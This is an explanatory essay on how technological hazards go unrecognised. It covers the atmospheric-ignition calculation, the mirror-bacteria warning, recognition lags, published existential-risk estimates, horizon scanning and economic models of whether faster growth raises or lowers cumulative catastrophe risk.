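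One fear was that a nuclear bomb would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough heat to make their neighbours fuse too. Three physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature, even on generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses. The margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, which no bomb then planned could reach. The physicists still recommended more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

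A calculation like this can give a very low probability and still be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the consequences in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If s is the chance that the argument is sound, then:

P(catastrophe) = s × P(catastrophe if sound) + (1 − s) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose an argument implies a risk of one in a billion if it is sound, but one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw, and the risk is one in a thousand when there is a flaw. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so checking the argument independently is more useful than making the calculation more precise.

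### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once. According to *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a laboratory might eventually make one, because chemists can already make long mirror-image nucleic acids and large mirror proteins, and other researchers are learning to build ordinary cells from non-living parts.

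Their main concern is that mirror bacteria could escape many natural controls, which depend on recognising molecules by their shape. Immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or break it down, so bacteria that entered through a small wound could multiply unchecked. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They expected drugs and resistant crops to protect only a small part of the living world. Engineers could make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, but someone else could later remove that safeguard.

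They called the analysis "necessarily uncertain" and wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first. They thought the capability was at least a decade away. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health.

#### Who disputes it

The most important disagreement is about whether mirror organisms could find enough food. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a 2026 modelling study that predicts they would struggle in the wild because they could not digest most natural nutrients. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, accept that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly but do not expect them to starve, because some nutrients, such as glycerol and pyruvate, have no handedness. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on a single suitable carbon source at concentrations as low as 20 micrograms per litre.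 Cooper signed the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to address the risk.

Mirror bacteria would spread only if they divided faster than they died. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, so their numbers stay constant. If mirror bacteria divided only 0.4 times a day because of poor food, but a lack of predators cut their death rate to 0.3 a day, their population would double about every seven days. If they divided only 0.2 times a day, they would die out. Nobody has measured either rate, and both would vary between environments.

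It is also hard to estimate how well the immune system would resist mirror microbes. The anthrax bacterium has an outer capsule made of a mirror-form amino acid, and a vaccine based on that material has produced antibodies. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* cites this as evidence that mammals would not be completely defenceless, although the response would lack the usual help from T cells and would probably be far from ideal. Cooper and Sweere explain that much depends on whether the parts of the immune system work in parallel, so that those still functioning could compensate for the others, or in series, so that one failure could disable a whole pathway. People born with either of two genetic defects that disable major parts of the immune system have a death rate of 40% or more despite aggressive treatment, but they concede that the comparison is imperfect.

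Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that he expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly and doubts the value of raising an alarm so early. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, has broader concerns. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that some mirror molecules could themselves be hazardous, for instance if they proved toxic or became pollutants.

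#### What scientific bodies have done since

At a February 2025 meeting in Asilomar, California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the original group in opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knows, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria has stopped.

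Official bodies have mostly tried to separate useful chemistry from dangerous biology. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, distinguishes individual mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs, from anything that can reproduce. It is less clear where research should stop. The World Health Organization (2026) reports that some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

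Attendees quoted in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a US National Academies workshop, saw large benefits and few risks in mirror molecules, but they thought that mirror cells able to live on nutrients without handedness might be dangerous. The National Academies' broader study, *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), concludes that synthetic cells do not generally create new categories of risk. It nevertheless uses a hypothetical mirror microbe to show why discussions of governance may need to begin before a technology exists. None of this work settles how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be, and most of the evidence still comes from isolated molecules and from comparisons with known diseases.

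### Why warnings come late

The most basic reason for late recognition is that some effects take time to appear. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere, and ozone levels vary naturally, so a small decline is hard to detect. Growth makes this worse because much of the total release is recent. If releases of a substance rise by 10% a year, the total ever released doubles about every seven years, so about half of it is less than seven years old. Scientists may therefore see little harm until shortly before the harm becomes large.

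Knowledge is also split between fields. The engineers who chose CFCs knew about refrigeration, flammability and toxicity, but had no reason to study the stratosphere. James Lovelock detected CFCs throughout the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. Around the same time, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out how chlorine destroys ozone, but they were considering chlorine from rockets and volcanoes. Molina and Rowland then linked CFCs to this ozone destruction. Similarly, before their work on nuclear winter, Sagan and two of his co-authors had studied how dust storms cool the surface of Mars.

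Recognising the danger of mirror bacteria required an even wider mix of expertise. Synthetic biologists knew how somebody might build them, but immunologists knew more about whether the body could fight them. In 2010 *Wired* asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens, and he first replied that they could not infect people. He later signed the 2024 warning.

Few people have a professional reason to look for such dangers. A manufacturer that finds a hazard in its product may lose a market, and a researcher may lose a project. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse) reports that the US National Science Foundation funded work towards mirror cells in 2019 and that recipients later changed their minds. The push to examine the danger came partly from a philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes) reports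 that somebody in its biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life, and that in 2019 it began to fund the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work on biosecurity. Zimmer (2024) reports that Esvelt took his own concerns to Open Philanthropy. Both accounts suggest that the investigation depended on a few people who happened to be interested.

None of these causes applied to the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The effect would have been immediate, the relevant physicists worked in the same laboratory, and they would have been among the first to die. The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly people would notice a slow danger with distant victims.

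### The Collingridge dilemma

Late recognition matters more if a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads, a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories, customers rely on the product, and change is slow and expensive. For example, the world was already making roughly 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year when Molina and Rowland published their warning.

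The dilemma is less severe when substitutes are available. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before the discovery of the ozone hole, because other propellants worked. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct or abandon, so that mistakes do less harm, because he did not think better forecasting could solve the problem.

That advice does not help with an organism that cannot be recalled once it has spread. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they appear would fail here, so prevention is the only reliable defence. Control is still fairly easy because making a mirror bacterium would take large investments and several technical breakthroughs.

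Early control can also be a mistake. A ban on CFCs in 1930 would have kept poisonous refrigerants in people's homes, and nobody then could have given a good reason for the ban. Adamala and colleagues argue that a mistaken ban on mirror bacteria would do little harm, because there are other ways to make the useful molecules. If they are right, early action can be justified even without a high probability of disaster. The argument would be much weaker for a technology with large benefits and no substitute.

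### How many hazards might be unrecognised now

A simple formula shows how arrival rates and recognition lags combine. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, states that the average number of people in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they wait. For hazards, the equivalent is:

unrecognised hazards = arrival rate × average recognition lag

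Suppose, as an illustration, that one new hazard arrives every ten years and each goes unrecognised for 20 years. The average number of unrecognised hazards is then 0.1 × 20, or two. It is the same if half the hazards are recognised at once and half after 40 years, because the average lag is still 20 years. With an average lag of 41 years, as for CFCs and nuclear winter, there would be about four.

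Neither the rate at which hazards arrive nor the lag before they are recognised is well known. The formula assumes that both are stable in the long run, but AI might speed up the arrival of hazards, their recognition or both. A warning that comes before a hazard should count as a lag of zero rather than a negative lag, because it cannot cancel out the years for which some other hazard went unnoticed.

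The historical cases are also biased, because a table can include only recognised hazards. A hazard introduced in 2000 with a lag of 44 years would not appear until 2044. Lists of recent hazards therefore omit the longest lags and make recognition look faster than it is. On the other hand, CFCs and nuclear winter are well known partly because the delay was striking, and a complete list might contain many hazards that people noticed promptly.

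The result is a count of hazards and not a probability of catastrophe. Two unrecognised hazards might both be very unlikely to cause one.

### Why past survival is weak evidence

Humanity's survival of every technology so far is weak evidence that the unrecognised hazards are mild. The record is short, and nobody can observe a history in which humanity died out (an observation selection effect). The long record of natural risks has the same bias, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found it to be modest in most of their models.

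Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) illustrated the effect in *Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose an event had a probability P of happening in the past, and humanity had a chance Q of surviving it. Among histories in which people are alive to look back, the share that contains the event is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is about 9%. Survivors who estimated the danger from its frequency in their own past would therefore greatly underestimate it. If Q is 100%, the share equals P and there is no bias.

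It is less clear what survivors should conclude from having survived. Suppose people in 1945 thought it equally likely that nuclear weapons carried no risk of extinction and that they carried a 2% risk each year. If the risk was 2% a year, the chance of surviving 81 years was about 19%. By the ordinary rules of probability, surviving that long lowers the chance that the weapons carried this risk from 50% to 16%. Someone who thinks survival carries no information, because survivors were bound to observe it, would stay at 50%.

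The philosopher John Leslie gave an example that counts against staying at 50%. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. He could not have observed his own death, but his survival gives him good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about when this reasoning applies to whole species.

The disagreement matters much less for catastrophes that would not cause extinction. A war that killed a billion people would leave more than seven billion to remember it. The absence of such a war since 1945 is therefore fairly ordinary evidence about how likely one is, though the record is short.

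### Numerical estimates

Published figures for technological risk are mostly judgements. The best-known ones cover different events and come from different methods.

| Estimate | Method | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference survey (2008) | Median of an informal questionnaire | Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 19% |
| Ord (2020) | One author's judgement | Existential catastrophe within 100 years from unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
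| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (2022), superforecasters | Median after structured debate | Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 1% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (2022), experts | Median after structured debate | Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 6% |

Sandberg and Bostrom ran the 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates of the chance of extinction were 5% each for AI and for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. People who attend such a conference are likely to be unusually worried, and the survey left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

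Policy documents can omit such cautions. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote in 2014 that participants had put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century above 10%, without describing the method. It then used the 10% figure to calculate that protection would be worth at least $200 billion a year. With a figure of 1%, the same calculation would give $20 billion.

Ord's estimate in *The Precipice*, 1 in 30 per century, is unusual because it covers only dangers that nobody has identified. He reasoned that scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of those that now seem important. Like the surprises of atomic energy and climate change, this reasoning does not lead to any particular number. Ord presented his figures as rough judgements that could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which here gives a range from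 about 1% to 10%. If there were two unrecognised hazards at any time, as in the illustration above, his estimate would mean that each had about a 1 in 5,900 chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year. There is no independent evidence for or against that rate.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more systematic attempt. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events a few months or years ahead. Participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, read other teams' arguments and revised their answers. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. The median probability given to a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. Months of debate narrowed the gap between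 the groups only slightly.

Their disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody can check the long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored some of the short-range questions in 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI. The more accurate participants did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either group's estimates.

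The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents. In a related survey of American college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given examples of other rare events for comparison. Experts may give more consistent answers than the public, but few people have practice distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

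Critics draw different conclusions from these weaknesses. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his series *Exaggerating the Risks* that high estimates often rest on little detailed argument, and that the people who offer them should carry the burden of proof. Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods in 2020, found strengths and weaknesses in all of them, and favoured using the numbers more carefully over abandoning them. A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on it, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small or nothing can be done about it. The estimates can justify further investigation, but they are too uncertain to rank unknown dangers precisely against known ones.

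### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of new risks or technologies. Tzezana thinks people can improve scanning and monitoring even though they know little about unknown risks. Many governments and the UN use horizon scanning. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) draws on 192 scientists and technologists, including experts from 11 scientific networks.

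William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at Cambridge, and his colleagues have run one of the best-documented horizon scans every year since 2009. About two dozen participants consult their contacts and submit short descriptions of little-known developments. Each participant then privately scores every submission for novelty and likely importance. The group meets to discuss the highest-scoring topics, and someone other than the proposer examines the evidence for each one. The participants then choose 15 in a second private vote. Private scoring reduces the influence of senior members, and a mix of specialists helps connect knowledge from different fields.

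Ten years later, Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the 15 topics from their first scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become much more prominent. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. This is a respectable record, but the team was judging its own work, and "moderate" is a flexible standard. The review also covered only the topics the scan had selected, whereas for catastrophic risk it is more important to know which dangers a scan missed.

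Screening for rare hazards also produces many false alarms. Suppose a scan examines 100 developments, two of which are dangerous, and flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. On average it will flag 1.6 dangerous developments and 9.8 harmless ones, so only about one warning in seven will be correct. The list could still be useful if someone has the money and expertise to investigate all of it. For mirror bacteria, 38 specialists had to work through a 300-page analysis before they were willing to issue a public warning.

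## Does faster development raise or lower the total risk?

Slowing development would delay new hazards and give people more time to recognise them, but it would also expose humanity to existing hazards for longer. Whether it would lower the total risk depends partly on how much of the danger is state risk, which comes from having a technology, and how much is transition risk, which comes from developing it.

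The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up all technology together typically lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. In a revision with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the narrower claim that some rate of growth minimises the total risk, and that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". The 2024 version builds the argument in stages, starting with state risk alone.

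### Passing through dangerous levels faster

If X is the cumulative risk, the chance of survival is:

S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(t) dt

Here δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, and the integral adds it up over all future time. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if X is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. This level covers protective abilities, such as detecting new diseases, as well as dangerous ones, such as engineering pathogens. If technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level exactly once, so the risk can be added up over levels of technology instead of over years:

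X = ∫ δ(A) × (dA/dt)^(−1) dA

The term dA/dt is the pace of development, and its inverse is the time spent at each level. Doubling the pace halves the time spent at every level, and so halves the risk from that time.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for the next 50 years, 0.3% a year for the 50 years after that, and zero from then on. Cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, and the chance of survival is 81.9%. If development went twice as fast, each stage would last 25 years, cumulative risk would be 0.1, and the chance of survival would be 90.5%.

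Acceleration can reduce the total risk even though it raises the risk for people alive at the start. At the original pace, the chance of a catastrophe in the first 50 years is 4.9%. At double the pace it is 9.5%, because the more dangerous stage arrives 25 years earlier. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades could therefore reasonably want to slow down, while someone who cares mainly about the distant future would want to speed up. This is the reverse of how people usually divide on the question.

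The result applies to lasting gains in technology, not to temporary booms. If technology jumped ahead for ten years and then fell back to its old path, the only change would be ten years at a more advanced level. The total risk would rise if that level was more dangerous than the one it replaced, and fall if it was safer.

#### When cumulative risk is infinite

If X, the hazard rate summed over all future time, is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference to the chance of survival, which is zero either way. A permanent acceleration might make survival possible. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2/A per century and technology starts at A = 1. If A grows in a straight line, as 1 + t with t in centuries, the hazard rate falls so slowly that X is infinite. If A grows as (1 + t)², X is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 81.9%.

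A catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually can still be a long way off. In this example, humanity would have a 25% chance of lasting another 100,000 years with linear growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when long-term survival is impossible, faster growth can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy. A civilisation that stayed forever at a hazard rate of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average. If it advanced quickly to a level where the rate stayed at 0.1%, it would last about 1,000 years.

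Permanent stagnation at any positive hazard rate makes X infinite. In one thought experiment, a disaster returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might have been much lower then than it is now, but humanity would have to go through the past century's industrialisation and nuclear standoffs again. If this kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

The model leaves out natural risks. Including them would strengthen the argument if technology helps people survive asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these risks are so low that the difference would probably be small.

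### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that without such a reason, people who want to reduce existential risk would have to speed up technology on the "blind hope" that the trend reverses. They find a reason in how rich societies spend their money. Environmental economists call it a Kuznets curve when pollution first rises with income and then falls as people become rich enough to pay for cleaner air. In an existential risk Kuznets curve, the hazard rate would rise and then fall in the same way.

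In their model, A is the most that society could consume with its technology. A planner chooses the share x that people actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for measures such as pandemic detection or by banning risky products. Consumption C is therefore A × x, and the hazard rate is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the scale. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard rate, and β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. If the planner instead halves x, which keeps consumption constant, the hazard rate halves, because 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2.

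That second calculation holds only if β is larger than α. Otherwise, even a society that spent all its new wealth on safety could not reduce the hazard rate, and it could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count that fall as another way of destroying civilisation.

#### Why the curvature of utility matters

The planner also needs to know how much an extra unit of consumption is worth. This value is C^(−γ), where C is consumption and γ is the curvature of utility. With γ at 1.5, doubling consumption reduces it by about 65%. A rich society therefore loses much less welfare than a poor one by giving up the same amount of consumption.

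While society is poor, the best choice is to consume everything, so x is 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. Eventually the planner starts to make sacrifices. From then on, a small proportional increase in consumption must do as much good as the extra risk does harm, which gives:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

The left side is the benefit of the extra consumption. On the right, v is the value of civilisation's future, discounted at the planner's chosen rate, and δ × v is the expected loss per year from catastrophe. Rearranging gives δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv), so the hazard rate δ falls when v grows faster than C^(1−γ).

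- If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so v levels off while consumption keeps growing. The hazard rate falls exponentially, X is finite, and survival is possible.
- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t. Each doubling of the elapsed time then adds about the same amount of cumulative risk, so X is infinite.
- If γ is below 1, v grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard rate settles at a positive constant. X is again infinite.

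With γ above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough for any positive discount rate, because even a fairly short-sighted planner would pay for safety once extra consumption was worth very little. Faster growth also gives the planner a second reason to be cautious. People who expect to be richer have more to lose, so they have reason to accept stricter safety measures before the wealth arrives.

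### What the simulation shows

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2%, and γ is 1.5. They choose the other settings so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year in 2024, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate change. In the simulation, the hazard rate rises until about 2049 and then falls, and the chance of survival from 2024 onward is about 65%.

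In the long run the hazard rate falls slowly, by 0.4% a year, so it takes about 173 years to halve. Consumption meanwhile grows by 0.8% a year instead of 2%. A survival chance of 65% corresponds to an X of 0.43, and the 25 years of rising risk contribute only about 0.03 of that. Almost all the danger in the simulation therefore comes after the peak, while society is already making large sacrifices for safety.

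The authors then let technology leap ten years ahead in 2024. This removes the risk that people would otherwise have faced in those ten years:

0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt from 0 to 10 = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

A decade of extra progress would raise the chance of survival from 65% to roughly 65.7%. That gain of 0.7 percentage points is large for humanity as a whole, but cutting the hazard rate by 10% at every future date would raise the chance of survival to 67.9%, a gain about four times as large.

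These figures are not forecasts, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the present hazard rate rather than estimating it. If the whole curve were ten times lower, the chance of survival would be about 96%, and the ten-year leap would add only about 0.1 percentage points. γ matters even more, because the result changes completely at 1. They take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, but one study they cite, by Raj Chetty, found a mean estimate of about 1 using evidence on how much people choose to work. All such estimates come from people with ordinary levels of wealth, while the model applies the same γ to people many times richer.

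The shape of the hazard function matters less to the main conclusion. In the basic model, the hazard rate rises only while nobody spends anything on safety, which is unrealistic. In a modified version, spending and risk rise together for a time before risk falls. In another version, safety measures work as independent safeguards, so a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. With the same values of γ and growth, the hazard rate then falls in the long run by 1% a year instead of 0.4%.

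Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that raising the level of technology can affect survival on a similar scale to lowering the planner's discount rate by the same proportion. With their simulation settings, though, lowering the discount rate has a considerably larger effect. A permanent 22% gain in technology, equal to the ten-year leap, eventually lowers the hazard rate at any given date by about 4%, while dividing the discount rate by the same factor, from 2% to about 1.64%, lowers it by about 15%. The technology gain has the larger effect only if γ is above 3.

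### When safety improves on its own schedule

The argument for acceleration can fail if some safety measures do not speed up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is A × x, and x falls as (1 + t)^(−2) however fast technology grows. The variable x could stand for policies and tools that improve with time alone. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, cumulative risk is:

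X = ∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k), for k below 1

| Growth of technology (k) | Cumulative risk (X) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stagnation) | 1 | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0 |

In this model, faster growth always makes survival less likely, and stagnation is safer than any positive rate of growth. Stagnation was fatal in the earlier model because it kept the hazard rate constant. Here the hazard rate falls even without growth, and new technology only slows the decline.

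The example is deliberately extreme, since x does not depend on how dangerous the world has become. The Kuznets model is extreme in the opposite way, because its planner adjusts x to technology immediately and optimally. Real safety measures probably fall between the two. Governments react to new dangers, but treaties, inspections and scientific understanding take time, and more money cannot always speed them up.

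### Risk from the act of development

A laboratory experiment might be dangerous only while somebody is carrying it out. To cover such cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the pace of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). If policy does not respond, cumulative risk becomes:

X = ∫ δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA

Doubling the pace multiplies the risk from a given stretch of development by 2^(ζ−1). That risk halves if ζ is 0 (pure state risk), stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2.

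When ζ = 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, as in Russian roulette. If humanity runs 100 experiments and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, it has a 90.5% chance of surviving all of them, whether they take ten years or fifty. Charles Jones makes this assumption in his models of the trade-off between growth and survival. ζ would be above 1 if experiments were more dangerous when run at the same time than in sequence, perhaps because there were too few inspectors to watch them all, and below 1 if running them together made each one safer.

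If all the danger comes from development, stopping is the safest choice because humanity never runs the later experiments. If development only slows down, humanity still runs every one of them. With ζ at 1, the slower pace changes when they happen but not the total risk.

#### How a policy response changes the result

A planner can respond to faster development by spending more on safety. Before this spending begins, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1. Once it has begun, the threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5. In the paper's main simulation, spending begins only around 2049, so the higher threshold would not apply until then.

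Their formula also makes it unusually cheap to protect against several experiments at once. If β is about 1, for example, halving consumption for a year roughly halves the risk from every experiment that year, so running two experiments in the same year rather than in sequence requires one such cut instead of two. This is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect an outbreak from any laboratory, but not for protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy. The authors say that their model is in no sense a thorough study of transition risk, and that the effect of acceleration remains ambiguous even with the best policy.

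### The speed that minimises risk

The 2024 and 2025 versions differ on what happens when state and transition risk occur together. In an earlier 2024 working paper, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) wrote that acceleration typically decreases the risk of a catastrophe ever occurring. The December 2024 version specified "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every field equally. The 2025 abstract replaces the general claim about acceleration with one about the risk-minimising rate, below which there is no trade-off between consumption and cumulative risk. It also criticises earlier research for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe.

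Faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", according to the revised text as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article. In the earlier notation, this means ζ is above 1. The risk-minimising growth rate may then be finite, but it is still positive if there is any state risk.

Suppose that a stretch of development at the present pace carries a state risk of 0.10 and a transition risk of 0.05, and that ζ is 2. Multiplying the pace by g then divides the state risk by g and multiplies the transition risk by g.

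| Pace compared with today (g) | State risk | Transition risk | Total (X) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 79.9% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 86.1% |
| 1.41 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.141 | 86.8% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 86.1% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 79.9% |

In this example, the safest pace is about 41% faster than today's, but going four times as fast as today is as dangerous as going half as fast. If today's state risk were 0.05 and its transition risk 0.10, the safest pace would be about 29% slower than today's. The safest pace is positive in both examples, so knowing that it is positive isn't enough to decide whether the world should speed up or slow down.

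2PM nevertheless concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes the failure of civilisation more likely. This follows only if the world is developing more slowly than the safest rate. Checking whether it is would require estimates of present state risk, present transition risk and ζ, and nobody has reliable estimates of any of them.

### How well policy has to work

The planner in the model acts for the whole world, knows the hazard rate and always makes the best trade-off. No such planner exists, and even if one did, it could not respond to a hazard that nobody had recognised. Rivalry between states is another problem. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one participant objected that states may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however much their citizens consume.

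Companies may have a similar problem. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence. Firms race to build it once the market exceeds a critical size, even though the expected value of succeeding is negative. Economic growth could enlarge the market for AI past that size, which would make firms less careful, the opposite of growth's effect on the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

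Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that actual policy may be far from optimal, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that argues this. They reply that policy only has to move eventually towards the point where an extra dollar of safety spending is worth as much as an extra dollar of consumption. They argue that slower development would reduce the total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that growth would otherwise bring.

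This reply works if policy is consistently lax. Suppose bad policy tripled the hazard rate at every level of technology. In the simulation, X would rise from 0.43 to 1.29 and the chance of survival would fall to about 27%. A ten-year leap would still raise that chance by about 0.9 percentage points, because the hazard rate would still depend only on technology. The reply works less well if policy takes a fixed number of years to catch up with each new danger, because faster development then leaves less time for policy to work at each level of technology.

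The model does not support opposition to regulation either. Strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes its hypothetical society safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their paper does not support the view, which some opponents of heavy AI regulation seem to hold, that strict regulation is never justified.

### Whether everything speeds up together

A balanced acceleration speeds up everything that affects the hazard rate, including institutions and scientific understanding as well as inventions. Few real policies come close. A subsidy for genetic engineering, for instance, might speed up the arrival of engineered pathogens but not of vaccines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that their result does not cover such a policy. They also agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing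 the speed of all research. This is an example of differential technological development, which speeds up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

An earlier version of the paper modeled a planner who divided researchers between consumption technology and safety technology. Numerical tests suggested that faster population growth, which provided more researchers, still lowered the total risk or left it unchanged. But this version also assumed that the planner divided the researchers optimally, so the result does not address the concern about poorly directed research.

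Acceleration might also be unbalanced because recognising new hazards takes time. Suppose 20 new hazards are due to appear, each goes unrecognised for 20 years, and each carries a 0.01% annual chance of catastrophe until it is recognised. Together they contribute 20 × 20 × 0.0001 = 0.04 to cumulative risk. If development doubles in speed but recognition still takes 20 years, the hazards arrive sooner but still contribute 0.04. Acceleration reduces this part of the risk only if recognition also gets faster. It could increase the risk, because more hazards would be unrecognised at the same time and could combine with each other.

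#### Safety research that needs time

Extra time helps if people use it to make a technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for a frontier AI company. State hazard builds up each month that an AI model of a given capability is in use. Step hazard, a form of transition risk, depends on how much capability increases, not how fast. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Delay by itself makes a catastrophe more likely, and it helps only if safety research reduces the danger by more than the extra months add.

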